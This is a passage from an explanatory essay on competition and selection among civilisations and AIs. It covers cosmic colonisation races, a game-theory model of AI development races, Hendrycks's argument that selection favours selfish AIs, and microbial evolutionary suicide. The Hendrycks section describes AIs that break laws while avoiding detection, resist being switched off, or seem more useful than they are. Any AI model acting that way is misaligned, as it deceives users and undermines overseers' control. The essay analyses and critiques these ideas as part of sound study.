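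One result is that, however many seeds a frontier oasis launches, on average only one survives to found a new colony. If an oasis launched a million seeds and two survived, its colonists could have launched earlier or aimed farther, lost one of the two, and still replaced themselves, and they would have pulled ahead of the frontier. Some colony will eventually do this, and the process stops only when no surplus growth remains to trade for speed, so frontier colonists have nothing to spare for any other purpose.

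Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore the rest. Even colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations, provided they keep their ancestors' preferences.

That proviso matters, and the model also leaves out slower waves of settlers with other goals and cooperation between colonies. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Selection also needs many generations to have much effect. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations, whereas settlers who send probes over very long distances would pass through few. Wei Dai also objected by email that each region might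 concentrate its resources on its border and leave its interior largely untouched. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said that somebody would have to work out a model.

The most promising reply is that agents who want flourishing worlds can expand as fast as anybody else, then turn to what they value once no rival can reach them. Such a time may come, since Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Carrying instructions for later needn't slow a probe much. If they slowed it by one part in a million, it would be ten thousand light-years behind after travelling ten billion light-years, which is about a tenth of our galaxy's width.

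The plan is hard to carry out because agents must pass it on unchanged through every copy and colony, give up what they want now for the sake of a very distant future, and be able to defend their territory once they stop racing. Firms and countries on Earth could try the same plan, but only if their race also has an end. Otherwise they would have to suppress their other goals forever, which is almost the same as not having them.

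### A race to build the first powerful AI

Competition can also erode safety, possibly within years rather than centuries. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how bad a team considers a rival's success, with 1 meaning as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

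When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but its win is more dangerous. With *n* teams and enmity *e*, these effects balance when safety equals *µ*/(*en*), where *µ* is the range of possible abilities divided by the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions. If the result exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. If *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 0.60 chance of disaster, while two teams take every precaution. The model's other formulas give the remaining figures.

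| Whose capability each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only its own | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everybody's | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Knowing how capable each team is makes things worse here, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety precautions to stay ahead.

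Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is 0.5, *µ* is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 0.03 with two teams and 0.013 with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When enmity and *µ* are both 0.5, letting two teams see each other's capability lowers the risk from 0.78 to 0.67.

Friendlier teams are always safer in the model. Halving enmity cuts the risk for the five uninformed teams from 0.60 to 0.20. When teams are uninformed, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters, so halving enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. A multi-agent civilisation could therefore greatly reduce this danger without reducing the number of agents.

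In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simpler race. In each round, a safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, although they had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was higher. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had made one in the previous round, and those who were behind also tended to take more risks. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

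This fits the idea that rivalry itself drives people to cut corners, but it is a loose test. The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses of 338 participants, which the researchers ran after their planned hypotheses had failed. Also, the danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

Governments may behave much the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. *Against racing to AGI* denies that racing is each side's best choice no matter what the other does. One reason it gives is that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. If that is right, rivals might slow down out of self-interest, without a world authority to make them.

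### Selection among the AIs

The AIs this competition produces may themselves evolve. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, observes that natural selection can occur without genes, as long as individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. AIs meet all three conditions, because developers adapt old models into new ones and customers copy what works for their competitors. A generation of AIs might last minutes, compared with decades for humans.

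Hendrycks expects the most successful AIs to be selfish, meaning that they promote their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will sometimes earn more and other firms will copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off, or that seems more useful than it is, will also tend to last longer. Even if some developers built altruistic AIs, less altruistic ones would outcompete them.

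He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The systems that replaced it learned on their own, and even their makers understand them less well.

The three conditions for selection almost certainly hold, but selection need not favour selfishness. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and breed at different rates, and people bred them to be friendly. AIs spread largely because people choose them, so the outcome depends heavily on whether buyers can tell a helpful AI from one that merely looks helpful. Since Deep Blue, developers have given up transparency for performance, which is worrying but isn't evidence that selfish systems won. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" so broadly that it can cover an AI that automates somebody's job.

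The law can change which AIs succeed. Suppose an AI that breaks the law earns its owner an extra $2 million a year, and the authorities catch one offender in ten each year. A fine of $10 million costs the owner $1 million a year on average, so breaking the law is still profitable. A fine of $30 million costs $3 million a year, so the law-abiding AI is more profitable. A single country can impose such a fine, but its firms may then lose business to firms in countries that don't. Bostrom raised the same difficulty about taxes. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process.

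### Three ways out

Bostrom holds that only a singleton could control evolution. Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that hardly anyone wants but that give an advantage. It would have to last, though. A government that broke up after a million years would have governed for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life. It might also become a global tyranny.

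Strong coordination among independent powers could achieve the same thing without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by dividing the sea into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving one spot along each day. They policed the system themselves. Countries likewise agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Coordination is harder when a bargain changes the balance of power. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory accordingly. The favoured country's share makes it stronger and able to demand more, so its rival has reason to refuse the deal.

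Technology might make promises easier to trust, but it could also help cheats. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote code that looked honest to expert readers, for use in an imaginary disarmament inspection. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons it still had. Some writers expect advanced AIs to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if these AIs resemble today's, the code may be no easier to read than a brain.

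Coordination that permanently bound everyone would also count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition, so the two disagree less on this point than they seem to.

A strong advantage for defence would let each group ignore its competitors. Before long-distance sailing, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep their way of life because no farmers could reach them. Of the three, only this advantage would allow agents to remain fully independent. It would also make a single bad agent easier to contain.

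Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If competition decides the future whenever all three are absent, the probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts these at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 should give an evolutionary future at least a 0.15 chance. A 0.2 chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AIs first would lower that figure to 0.12. To get the original figure below 1% with equal confidence at every step, a person would have to be at least 78% sure that each way out would work, given that the earlier ones had failed.

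The calculation assumes that there are only three ways out. The traits people value could survive without any of them if keeping those traits put agents at almost no competitive disadvantage, or if enough agents kept abandoning the purely competitive life. The calculated minimum would then be too high.

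## Check whether selection can destroy the population it acts on

In Bostrom's bleak futures, the winners lose what people value but keep multiplying. Selection can also kill the winners. In what biologists call evolutionary suicide, individuals in a healthy population evolve adaptations that benefit those who have them but cause the population to die out. If this can happen to competing superintelligences, a multi-agent civilisation might end without a war, an accident or any agent wanting to cause harm.

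*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) describes a simple counterexample to Charles Darwin's claim that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". Consumers live on a resource that cannot renew itself once it becomes too scarce. A consumer that harvests harder gets more food and leaves more offspring, whatever the others do, so selection keeps favoring harder harvesting until the resource collapses and the consumers starve.

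### A shared good in a stirred vessel

A chemostat is a laboratory vessel into which fresh nutrient solution flows while an equal amount of the mixture, cells included, flows out. Microbes survive there only if they grow as fast as the flow removes them. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (Schuster, Foxall and colleagues, 2017) models two strains that can absorb their food only after an enzyme breaks it down. One strain, called cooperators, makes the enzyme and releases it into the liquid, so every cell can absorb the digested food. The other, called cheaters, makes no enzyme and uses all its food for growth.

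The model follows raw nutrient *S*, digested nutrient *P*, enzyme *E*, cooperators *X*₁ and cheaters *X*₂. The flow *D* washes all five out at the same rate and brings in raw nutrient at concentration *S*₀. *G* is the rate of digestion, which is zero without enzyme. *F* is the rate at which a cell eats, which is zero without digested food. In units where one unit of food makes one unit of cells, the equations are:

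- raw nutrient: d*S*/d*t* = *D*(*S*₀ − *S*) − *G*
- digested nutrient: d*P*/d*t* = *G* − (*X*₁ + *X*₂)*F* − *DP*
- enzyme: d*E*/d*t* = (1 − *q*)*X*₁*F* − *DE*
- cooperators: d*X*₁/d*t* = *X*₁(*qF* − *D*)
- cheaters: d*X*₂/d*t* = *X*₂(*F* − *D*)

The last two lines differ only by *q*, the share of its food that a cooperator spends on its own growth. Subtracting the cheaters' growth rate from the cooperators' leaves −(1 − *q*)*F*, so the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls whenever there is digested food. Eventually too few cooperators remain to make the enzyme, the digested food runs out, and the flow washes both strains away. Schuster and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how few cheaters there are at the start, even if the flow and the food supply fluctuate. Cooperators on their own can persist indefinitely if they start with a little enzyme or digested food.

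In the paper's numerical example, cooperators use a fifth of their food to make enzyme. The equations imply that cooperators alone settle at a population of 0.58, where 1 is the concentration of the incoming nutrient. If one cell in a million were a cheater, cheaters would need about 37 complete changes of the liquid to reach 1% of the population, but only about 23 more to reach two-thirds. The table gives the population the vessel could support at each stage if the mix of cooperators and cheaters changed slowly enough for everything else to settle.

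| Cooperators' share of the cells | Population the vessel can support |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 35% | 0.21 |
| Below about 32% | None |

By the time half the cells cheat, the population has lost only about a quarter of its size, and then a much smaller change in the mix drives it extinct. Evolutionary suicide is typically this sudden. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite a proof that it cannot happen where a population would shrink smoothly to zero, so population size may give little warning. In one version of their harvesting model the warning is clearer, because the population's size fluctuates widely before extinction. Selection in that version always favours whatever scores higher on one fixed measure of fitness, and the population improves by that measure until it is extinct.

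### Cheaters in the laboratory

The chemostat result assumes perfect mixing and no hidden disadvantage to cheating, and real microbes may escape it if either assumption fails. The best-known tests use *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, tens of thousands of its cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become tough spores that can survive until conditions improve, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants make few spores alone but more than their share when they starve alongside normal cells.

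Their advantage can be large. In one experiment in *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*, a cheater strain made up 1% of the starving cells and about 25% of the living spores. Its odds rose 33-fold in a single round, from 1:99 to 1:3. Another 33-fold rise would bring it to about 92% of the spores, leaving few normal cells to build the next fruiting body. The cheater lost this advantage when its partners carried a particular mutation in the gene *rpoB*, so a small change in the cooperators can be enough to remove a cheater's advantage.

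Parvinen and Dieckmann cite a 2003 experiment by Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer as a case of evolutionary suicide in living organisms. But the outcome is much less consistent than the theorem suggests. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, *Myxococcus* cheaters have repeatedly spread fast in the laboratory, but the population crashed or died out in only some cases.

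One reason is that cheaters often do worse as they become common. *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development* (Hoang, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) found that a mutant that exploits a signal from normal cells can cheat only if the mixture starts with enough normal cells. *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* describes a similar pattern in another bacterium, whose cheaters gain less as they become more common. If the cheaters' gain reaches zero before the shared good runs out, they can coexist with cooperators.

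A population in which cooperators and cheaters coexist may still be fragile. Yeast cells that make a sugar-digesting enzyme keep only about 1% of the glucose they produce and release the rest, which feeds cheaters that don't make the enzyme. MIT News' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* describes large colonies that had enough cooperators to settle into a stable mixture, but the cheaters made colonies less likely to survive stress. Checking only whether a colony was alive would not have revealed this.

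*Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (Fiegna and Velicer, 2005) describes another route to extinction. The researchers took nine *Myxococcus* strains from distant places, all good at forming spores on their own, and starved them together in all 36 possible pairs. In most pairings, at least one strain strongly harmed the other. In a majority, both strains harmed each other and the total number of spores fell, sometimes to zero. These were short contests between existing strains, so they resemble a war between strangers more than evolutionary suicide. AIs that cooperate perfectly with their own copies might likewise be dangerous to copies of other AIs.

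### A hundred sites instead of one

Soil is full of microbes that use food to make and release enzymes, so something outside the stirred vessel must limit cheaters. Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020), in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, looked for it with a model in which strains can cheat to different degrees. Each cell uses some share of its food to make enzyme, and mutations raise or lower that share slightly.

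In one isolated, well-mixed site, a strain that puts slightly less of its food into making enzyme grows faster than its parent strain, because both eat the same digested food. Strains that make less and less enzyme tend to take over, until the site produces too little food to keep any cells alive. Abs and colleagues ran ten simulations of a site with about ten cells, which at first put half their food into making enzyme. Without mutation the populations generally lasted, but with mutation most of them died out. This didn't require any strain to stop making enzyme entirely, so a rule against blatant cheating would not have saved the populations.

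The researchers then joined a hundred sites into a grid. Three in ten new cells try to move to a neighbouring site and succeed if one is empty. If all the neighbouring sites are full, there is a 1% chance that a small disturbance kills everything in one of them and makes room for the new cell. Otherwise the new cell stays in its original site. Cooperation could now survive, but only under two conditions.

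The population survives only if different strains stay in separate sites. Because newcomers enter only empty sites, each strain lives mainly on what its own enzymes digest. A site full of slight cheaters has less food, grows fewer cells and sends out fewer colonists, so more generous strains take over the empty sites. If newcomers could settle among the residents, slight cheaters would spread over the whole grid and the population would eventually die out. Splitting a population into a hundred parts is therefore not enough to protect it.

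The digested food also had to stay near the cells that produced it. When it leaked quickly into neighbouring sites, selection pushed enzyme production towards zero. When leakage was a hundred times slower, cells evolved to use about 20% of their food to make enzyme instead of 2%.

Freund (2023), in *Ecology and evolution of synergy and antagonism among microbes*, tested how mixing affects living *Myxococcus*. She and her colleagues rebuilt three natural groups, each from several strains that had shared a fruiting body, and put nine colonies on each of eight plates. The bacteria went through fifteen rounds of growth and starvation. On four plates the researchers pooled all the spores between rounds, and on the other four they kept spores from different places apart. By the end, strains from the unpooled plates spread faster on average. Paired strains from the same group harmed each other overall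 only if the group had been pooled. Some of this harm may date from the first pooling, which combined strains that were already hostile to each other, but the result fits the prediction that mixing undermines cooperation.

Distance can also help by letting cooperators evolve differently from one another. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* describes *Myxococcus* cheaters that exploit the strain they come from but are much less able to exploit cooperators that evolved elsewhere.

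For a civilisation, the number of separate sites matters here, and it may be very different from the number of agents. A thousand AI firms that trade in one market, copy one another's software within hours and depend on the same atmosphere amount to one site, like the stirred vessel. Ten settlements around different stars, each living on resources it maintains for itself, are much more like the grid. A singleton could also create such a grid by giving its regions separate resources and limiting what passes between them.

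The comparison has two weak points. First, cells in the model cannot seize an occupied site, but an armed society might conquer a generous neighbour instead of waiting for it to fail, so separation would protect cooperators only if defence were strong. Second, the grid works partly because populations in some sites die and others replace them. That is acceptable if the aim is for some intelligence to survive, but a disaster if all the humans live in a site that fails.

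### Dead ends in nature

Most species that ever lived are extinct, and biologists usually blame a change in the environment. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) suggests that adaptation itself may explain some of these extinctions instead. The support is largely mathematical. In *Can adaptation lead to extinction?*, López-Sepulcre and Rankin attribute the prediction to a few highly mathematical models.

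In these models, whether selection destroys a population can also depend on details. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that evolve rules for choosing where to settle. Selection usually led them to avoid crowds and made their numbers steadier, but occasionally it drove them extinct. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (Hin and de Roos, 2019) models predators whose young compete for food with the prey they will later hunt. Selection for specialising in one stage of life drives the predators extinct, unless the adults also eat some of their own young. Few people would have guessed that cannibalism could save a species, which is a reason to distrust quick predictions about which kinds of competition are fatal.

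Selection may also be driving some living lineages towards extinction, though more slowly. A female that reproduces without sex does not need to produce sons, so her descendants can multiply up to twice as fast as those of a sexual rival. A plant that fertilises itself can set seed without a partner. Both may suffer in the long run because they lose much of the reshuffling of genes that helps a lineage shed harmful mutations and adapt to new conditions. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists asexual animals and self-fertilising plants, along with large mammals, among the cases in which a trait that benefits individuals may make their species more likely to die out.

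This is a weaker claim than the label "dead end" suggests. Many of these lineages leave few fossils, so biologists estimate extinction rates largely from the family trees of the survivors, and Jablonski suggests that the examples should be re-examined. Bdelloid rotifers, which are microscopic freshwater animals, are one exception. Nobody has ever found a male, yet the group has lasted for tens of millions of years and includes hundreds of species. Giving up ordinary sex is evidently not always fatal, though rotifers may have other ways of exchanging genes.

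The survival of life as a whole is only modest comfort. When a species ruins itself, others take its place, and the species that remain tend to be those whose members compete less destructively. This selection among species works because there are millions of them. Humanity has one civilisation, and if it ruined itself, there might be no other to replace it.

### What foresight changes

Unlike bacteria, intelligent agents might foresee a collapse and could agree to stop long before it happens. But an agent that fully understands the danger can still gain by adding to it.

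Suppose an agent saves 1 unit by skipping a precaution, but this adds a 1% chance of a collapse that causes a loss of 500 units, split equally among all agents. The total expected loss is 5 units. A lone agent would bear all of it, so it keeps the precaution. With four agents, each expects to lose 1.25 units by skipping, so they also keep it. With ten, each expects to lose only 0.5 units, so each gains by skipping even when it calculates the risk correctly.

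Foresight may therefore be enough for one agent or a handful, which is an advantage of concentrated power. But this advantage depends on estimating the risk correctly. A lone agent that put the added risk at 0.1% would expect to lose only 0.5 units, so it would skip the precaution too, and nobody could overrule it. In a group of ten, a member with a better estimate could at least warn the others.

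Ten agents need some way to enforce restraint, such as fines that cost an offender more than half a unit on average. They would also have to agree on who pays for the inspections, since each would prefer to leave that to the others.

None of this strictly requires a ruler. *'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria* (Infection Control Today, 2011) reports that two biologists at Indiana University found that even cooperative bacteria can evolve to suppress cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* adds that this happened in *Myxococcus* under continuous exploitation, probably because the new strain produced something that inhibits the cheaters. It also reports that in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cooperators make cyanide and cheaters lack the enzyme to break it down. Rival states or AIs might imitate this by making access to essentials such as energy or computer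 chips depend on keeping the agreement.

Such a system has to exist before the collapse, and the bacteria that evolved one were lucky to survive their cheaters long enough to do so. Agents with foresight can build one in advance, but they can also hide violations, look for loopholes or move on once they have exhausted the group they exploit. Foresight may even speed up the collapse. An agent that expects the others to cheat and the shared good to be lost whatever it does has good reason to stop contributing and take what it can while something is left.

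## Compare how one searcher and many searchers get stuck

A civilisation can avoid ruin and still get stuck on a local optimum. Many agents might find better solutions than one agent could, because they would start from different places and try different things. Biologists have tested a version of this idea on microbes, and other researchers have tested it on teams of people and programs, with mixed results. The results suggest that success depends on how many independent attempts a civilisation makes, which can differ from how many agents it has.

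### Wright's way across the valley

Sewall Wright, who introduced the fitness landscape, worried that a large population would climb the nearest peak and stay there. His solution, the shifting balance theory, starts with a species divided into many small, partly isolated groups. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, describe how it is supposed to work. Drift carries some groups downhill, against selection, to the foot of another peak. Selection then moves them to the top. Groups on higher peaks send out more migrants, so their traits eventually spread through the whole species.

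Wright's mathematics shows why the groups must be small. The rate at which a population moves from one peak to another is proportional to (*W*₀/*W*₁)²ᴺ, where *N* is the number of breeding individuals, *W*₁ is average fitness on the peak they leave, and *W*₀ is average fitness at the lowest point of the crossing. Suppose fitness is 1 on the present peak, 0.95 at the lowest point of the crossing, and 1.05 on the far peak.

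| Breeding individuals | Relative rate of crossing to the higher peak | Share of time eventually spent there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 200 | 0.000000001 | over 99.99% |

A group of five often crosses to the higher peak but often slips back. A group of two hundred would almost never reach that peak, though it would almost never leave once there. Groups of about twenty can reach the peak and stay there fairly well, and migration could then carry what they find to everyone else.

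Coyne and colleagues accept that small groups sometimes cross valleys like this, but they doubt that much of evolution depends on it, partly because populations often have an easier route. For example, if birds eat either small or large seeds, a bird with a medium bill handles both badly. But a population whose average bill is medium may contain many small-billed and large-billed birds that feed well, so average fitness need not fall as the population moves from small bills to large ones.

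They also object that a design found by drift may not spread. If it needed luck to take over its home group, it will need luck again in any new group, because selection works against it while it is rare, as it does against the first left-coiling snail.

Fruit flies in California are a partial exception. Mothers pass on a bacterium that causes uninfected females to have fewer young when they mate with infected males. The infection tends to die out while it is rare, but it spreads once it passes about 15% of a local population. It probably passed that threshold somewhere by chance, and it then spread through the species in a wave. But the flies ended up about 2% less fit than before. Coyne and colleagues reviewed natural examples, including snail coiling, and found none in which the whole process had raised a population's fitness. The experiments with snakes came after their review.

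Other biologists defended Wright, and Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000) rejected the theory again in reply. Coyne recalls in *Teaching Evolution* that James Crow, a colleague of Wright's, gave up the theory after reading the critique.

Intelligent agents don't need drift, because they can accept a temporary loss on purpose. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single day. Drivers could not have switched one at a time, because a mixture of the two would have been worse than either. A single authority has an advantage in crossing valleys of this kind, provided it knows that the far side is worth reaching. Many independent agents face the problem that Coyne and colleagues found in Wright's theory. A region that discovers a better currency or legal system may be unable to pass it on if the new system is only beneficial once most of the neighbours have it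 too.

### Tortoises, hares and stuck bacteria

Even without drift, a divided population might do better because its parts can explore different peaks at the same time. Nahum (2013), in *Enhancing Evolution*, tested this with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each of ten populations filled a plate of 96 wells. Every twelve hours the researchers moved a little of each well's contents into fresh food, and each well then had a one-in-three chance of receiving bacteria from another well. These migrants came only from the four adjacent wells in five of the populations, and from anywhere on the plate in the other five.

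After 12 transfers, the bacteria with local migration were less fit than the well-mixed bacteria. After 36 transfers, they were fitter and had accumulated more mutations. Nahum compares the two groups to the tortoise and the hare. A useful mutation spreads quickly through a well-mixed population and commits the whole population to one fitness peak. When migration is local, the mutation spreads slowly, so bacteria in distant parts of the plate can climb different peaks before the fittest take over.

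The starting strain carried mutations that reduced its fitness and grew in a low dose of antibiotic, so it may have started on a slope below several peaks. The wells also held large numbers of bacteria, so drift had little influence. The experiment therefore supports Wright's idea of exploring in parallel, but it did not test his idea of drifting across valleys.

Nahum found the same pattern in simulations where he could choose the landscape. Each digital organism had fifteen genes that were either on or off, and *K* was the number of other genes that affected each gene's contribution to fitness. When *K* was 0, the landscape had one peak, and organisms that could migrate anywhere reached it sooner. When *K* was above 3, organisms that could only migrate locally ended up fitter.

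A similar experiment with yeast, which Nahum discusses, found the opposite. Populations with more migration evolved higher fitness, and even the best isolated groups did no better on average than a well-mixed population. This would make sense if the yeast were on a smooth landscape, where every path leads to the same summit and exploring separately only wastes time. Coyne and colleagues likewise found that artificial selection in divided populations had not outperformed selection in large ones.

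The drawback of complete isolation is that successful searchers can't help those that get stuck. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor, and his laboratory has kept them apart ever since. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* finds lasting differences in their fitness after 40,000 to 60,000 generations, with a standard deviation of about 5%. If those differences followed a bell curve, the best of twelve would typically be about 8% above the average. One population, called Ara+1, had the lowest fitness at every point tested. It should have had the most room for improvement, yet it improved the least, so it seems to have got stuck. Without the other eleven for comparison, nobody would know that Ara+1 had done badly, but they can't help it because the populations never mix.

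Small populations also differ more from one another, which is useful only if somebody can pick out the best. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* describes 24 small and 6 large populations of *E. coli*, with about fifty times as many bacteria in the large ones. After 500 generations, the small populations had adapted more unevenly. Small populations may do worse on average, though. In *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, larger populations generally reached higher peaks across eight fitness landscapes that biologists had measured. Populations of intermediate size did best on only two of the eight.

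Changing conditions can also make searchers diverge. *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments* followed 42 populations for 2,000 generations under seven food regimes. Populations under the same regime differed most from one another when the food supply fluctuated.

The pattern of migration between groups may matter as well. In the models in *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (Servajean, Alexandre and Bitbol, 2024), dividing a population hardly changes which mutations spread if every group receives as many migrants as it sends. If a central group sends out migrants at a higher rate than it receives them, selection weakens. The population then tends to reach a higher peak at first, but it takes longer to get there and has lower average fitness over the long run. This doesn't contradict the tortoise result, because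 Servajean and colleagues assume that mutations are so rare that each one spreads everywhere or disappears before the next arrives, so different groups can't climb different peaks at once.

Nobody knows whether the landscape of possible civilisations is smooth or rugged. The geneticist Ronald Fisher argued, as Coyne and colleagues recount, that true peaks should be rare when a design has many traits, because some change will usually improve it. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, and suggest that biological and cultural systems may have no true peaks.

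Adding choices makes each design less likely to be a peak, but the number of designs grows even faster, so the number of peaks rises. Suppose a design consists of *L* yes-or-no choices and every combination gets a random score. A design is a peak if it beats all *L* neighbours that differ from it by one choice. This happens with probability 1/(*L* + 1), so there are about 2ᴸ/(*L* + 1) peaks. With 15 choices, one design in 16 is a peak, which gives 2,048 peaks on average. With 30 choices, only one in 31 is a peak, but there are nearly 35 million peaks. Similar real designs usually perform alike, so real landscapes should be smoother than this, but a civilisation with a huge number of options may still get stuck.

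### Mixed teams and teams of stars

Unlike bacteria, problem solvers can continue from where others gave up. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page based a theorem on this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

Suppose there are ten possible designs, and solver A reaches the best one from seven of the ten starting points. From the other three, A gets stuck at design 4. Solver B searches like A and gets stuck at the same design. Solver C reaches the best design from only four starting points, but it gets stuck at designs 2 and 7. A and B together still succeed from only seven starting points. A and C together succeed from all ten, because each can improve on the designs where the other gets stuck.

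Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a random team from a large enough pool of solvers will beat a team of the pool's best individuals. The proof assumes that all solvers agree on which designs are better and never make a design worse. It also assumes that no solver reaches the best design from every starting point, that one solver is better on average than all the others, and that for every design except the best, someone in the pool can improve on it.

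The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that these conditions leave the theorem almost nothing to prove. If every design except the best can be improved by at least one type of solver, a random team large enough to include every type must reach the best. And since the theorem draws a huge pool from a limited number of types, the pool's top performers are all copies of the same solver. The theorem therefore compares a team that has every type of solver with a team of copies that all get stuck in the same places.

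Thompson also argued that Hong and Page's simulations showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer disputed this in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). But *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), which Singer co-wrote, found that Hong and Page's result depends heavily on the landscape. They had given neighbouring designs unrelated scores, so skill in one place helped little elsewhere. On smoother landscapes, where expertise carries over, teams of the best solvers can win.

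Even where the theorem holds, it is about methods rather than separate minds. One solver that used A's method until it got stuck and then switched to C's would do exactly as well as A and C together. Ten agents who all used A's method would do no better than A.

### Why talking less can help

Many searchers gain little from their numbers if they all copy the first good answer. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each agent in their model copied a neighbour that was doing better, or tried a small change of its own if there was no such neighbour. When every agent could see all the others, the group improved quickly and then settled on one solution. Groups with fewer connections improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions, much like Nahum's tortoises.

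Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), which models scientists choosing between rival methods using their own results and their neighbours'. Suppose a new treatment works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. A trial of the new treatment on ten patients has about a 17% chance of fewer than five successes, which would make it look worse than the old one. If all doctors rely on that one trial, they may abandon the better treatment and never learn of their mistake. If five groups each run their own trial, the chance that all five are misled is about one in eight thousand, so at least one group will almost certainly keep testing the new treatment.

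Fewer connections don't always help. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, found that they help in Zollman's kind of model only when the problem is hard, for instance because the options are nearly equal and the data are scarce. On easier problems, scientists do better by sharing everything. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Mason and Watts had groups of sixteen people search a landscape for oil in an online game. The better-connected groups did better, even though the landscape had misleading peaks.

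So a multi-agent civilisation whose members share everything instantly may search like one agent. If its members share nothing, most could stay on low peaks forever. The best amount of contact probably changes over time, with more separation early in a search and more sharing once members have results to share. A single authority could plan such a schedule, while independent rivals might keep discoveries secret for other reasons.

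### The case for "many, not one"

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep breakthroughs should come from teams of AIs that think differently, rather than from a single superintelligent agent. Such teams explore more possibilities, keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, and can let some members take risks while others check the evidence. The Wright brothers, for example, could work on powered flight while most experts thought it hopeless, because they didn't need the experts' agreement to try.

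The sources behind this argument support a narrower conclusion. Singer and Garzino Demo report no experiment of their own. They cite Hong and Page for the claim that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on difficult problems, but don't discuss Thompson's objections. They rely on Zollman, and on Lazer and Friedman, for the point about keeping unpopular ideas alive, and those results also depend on the problem.

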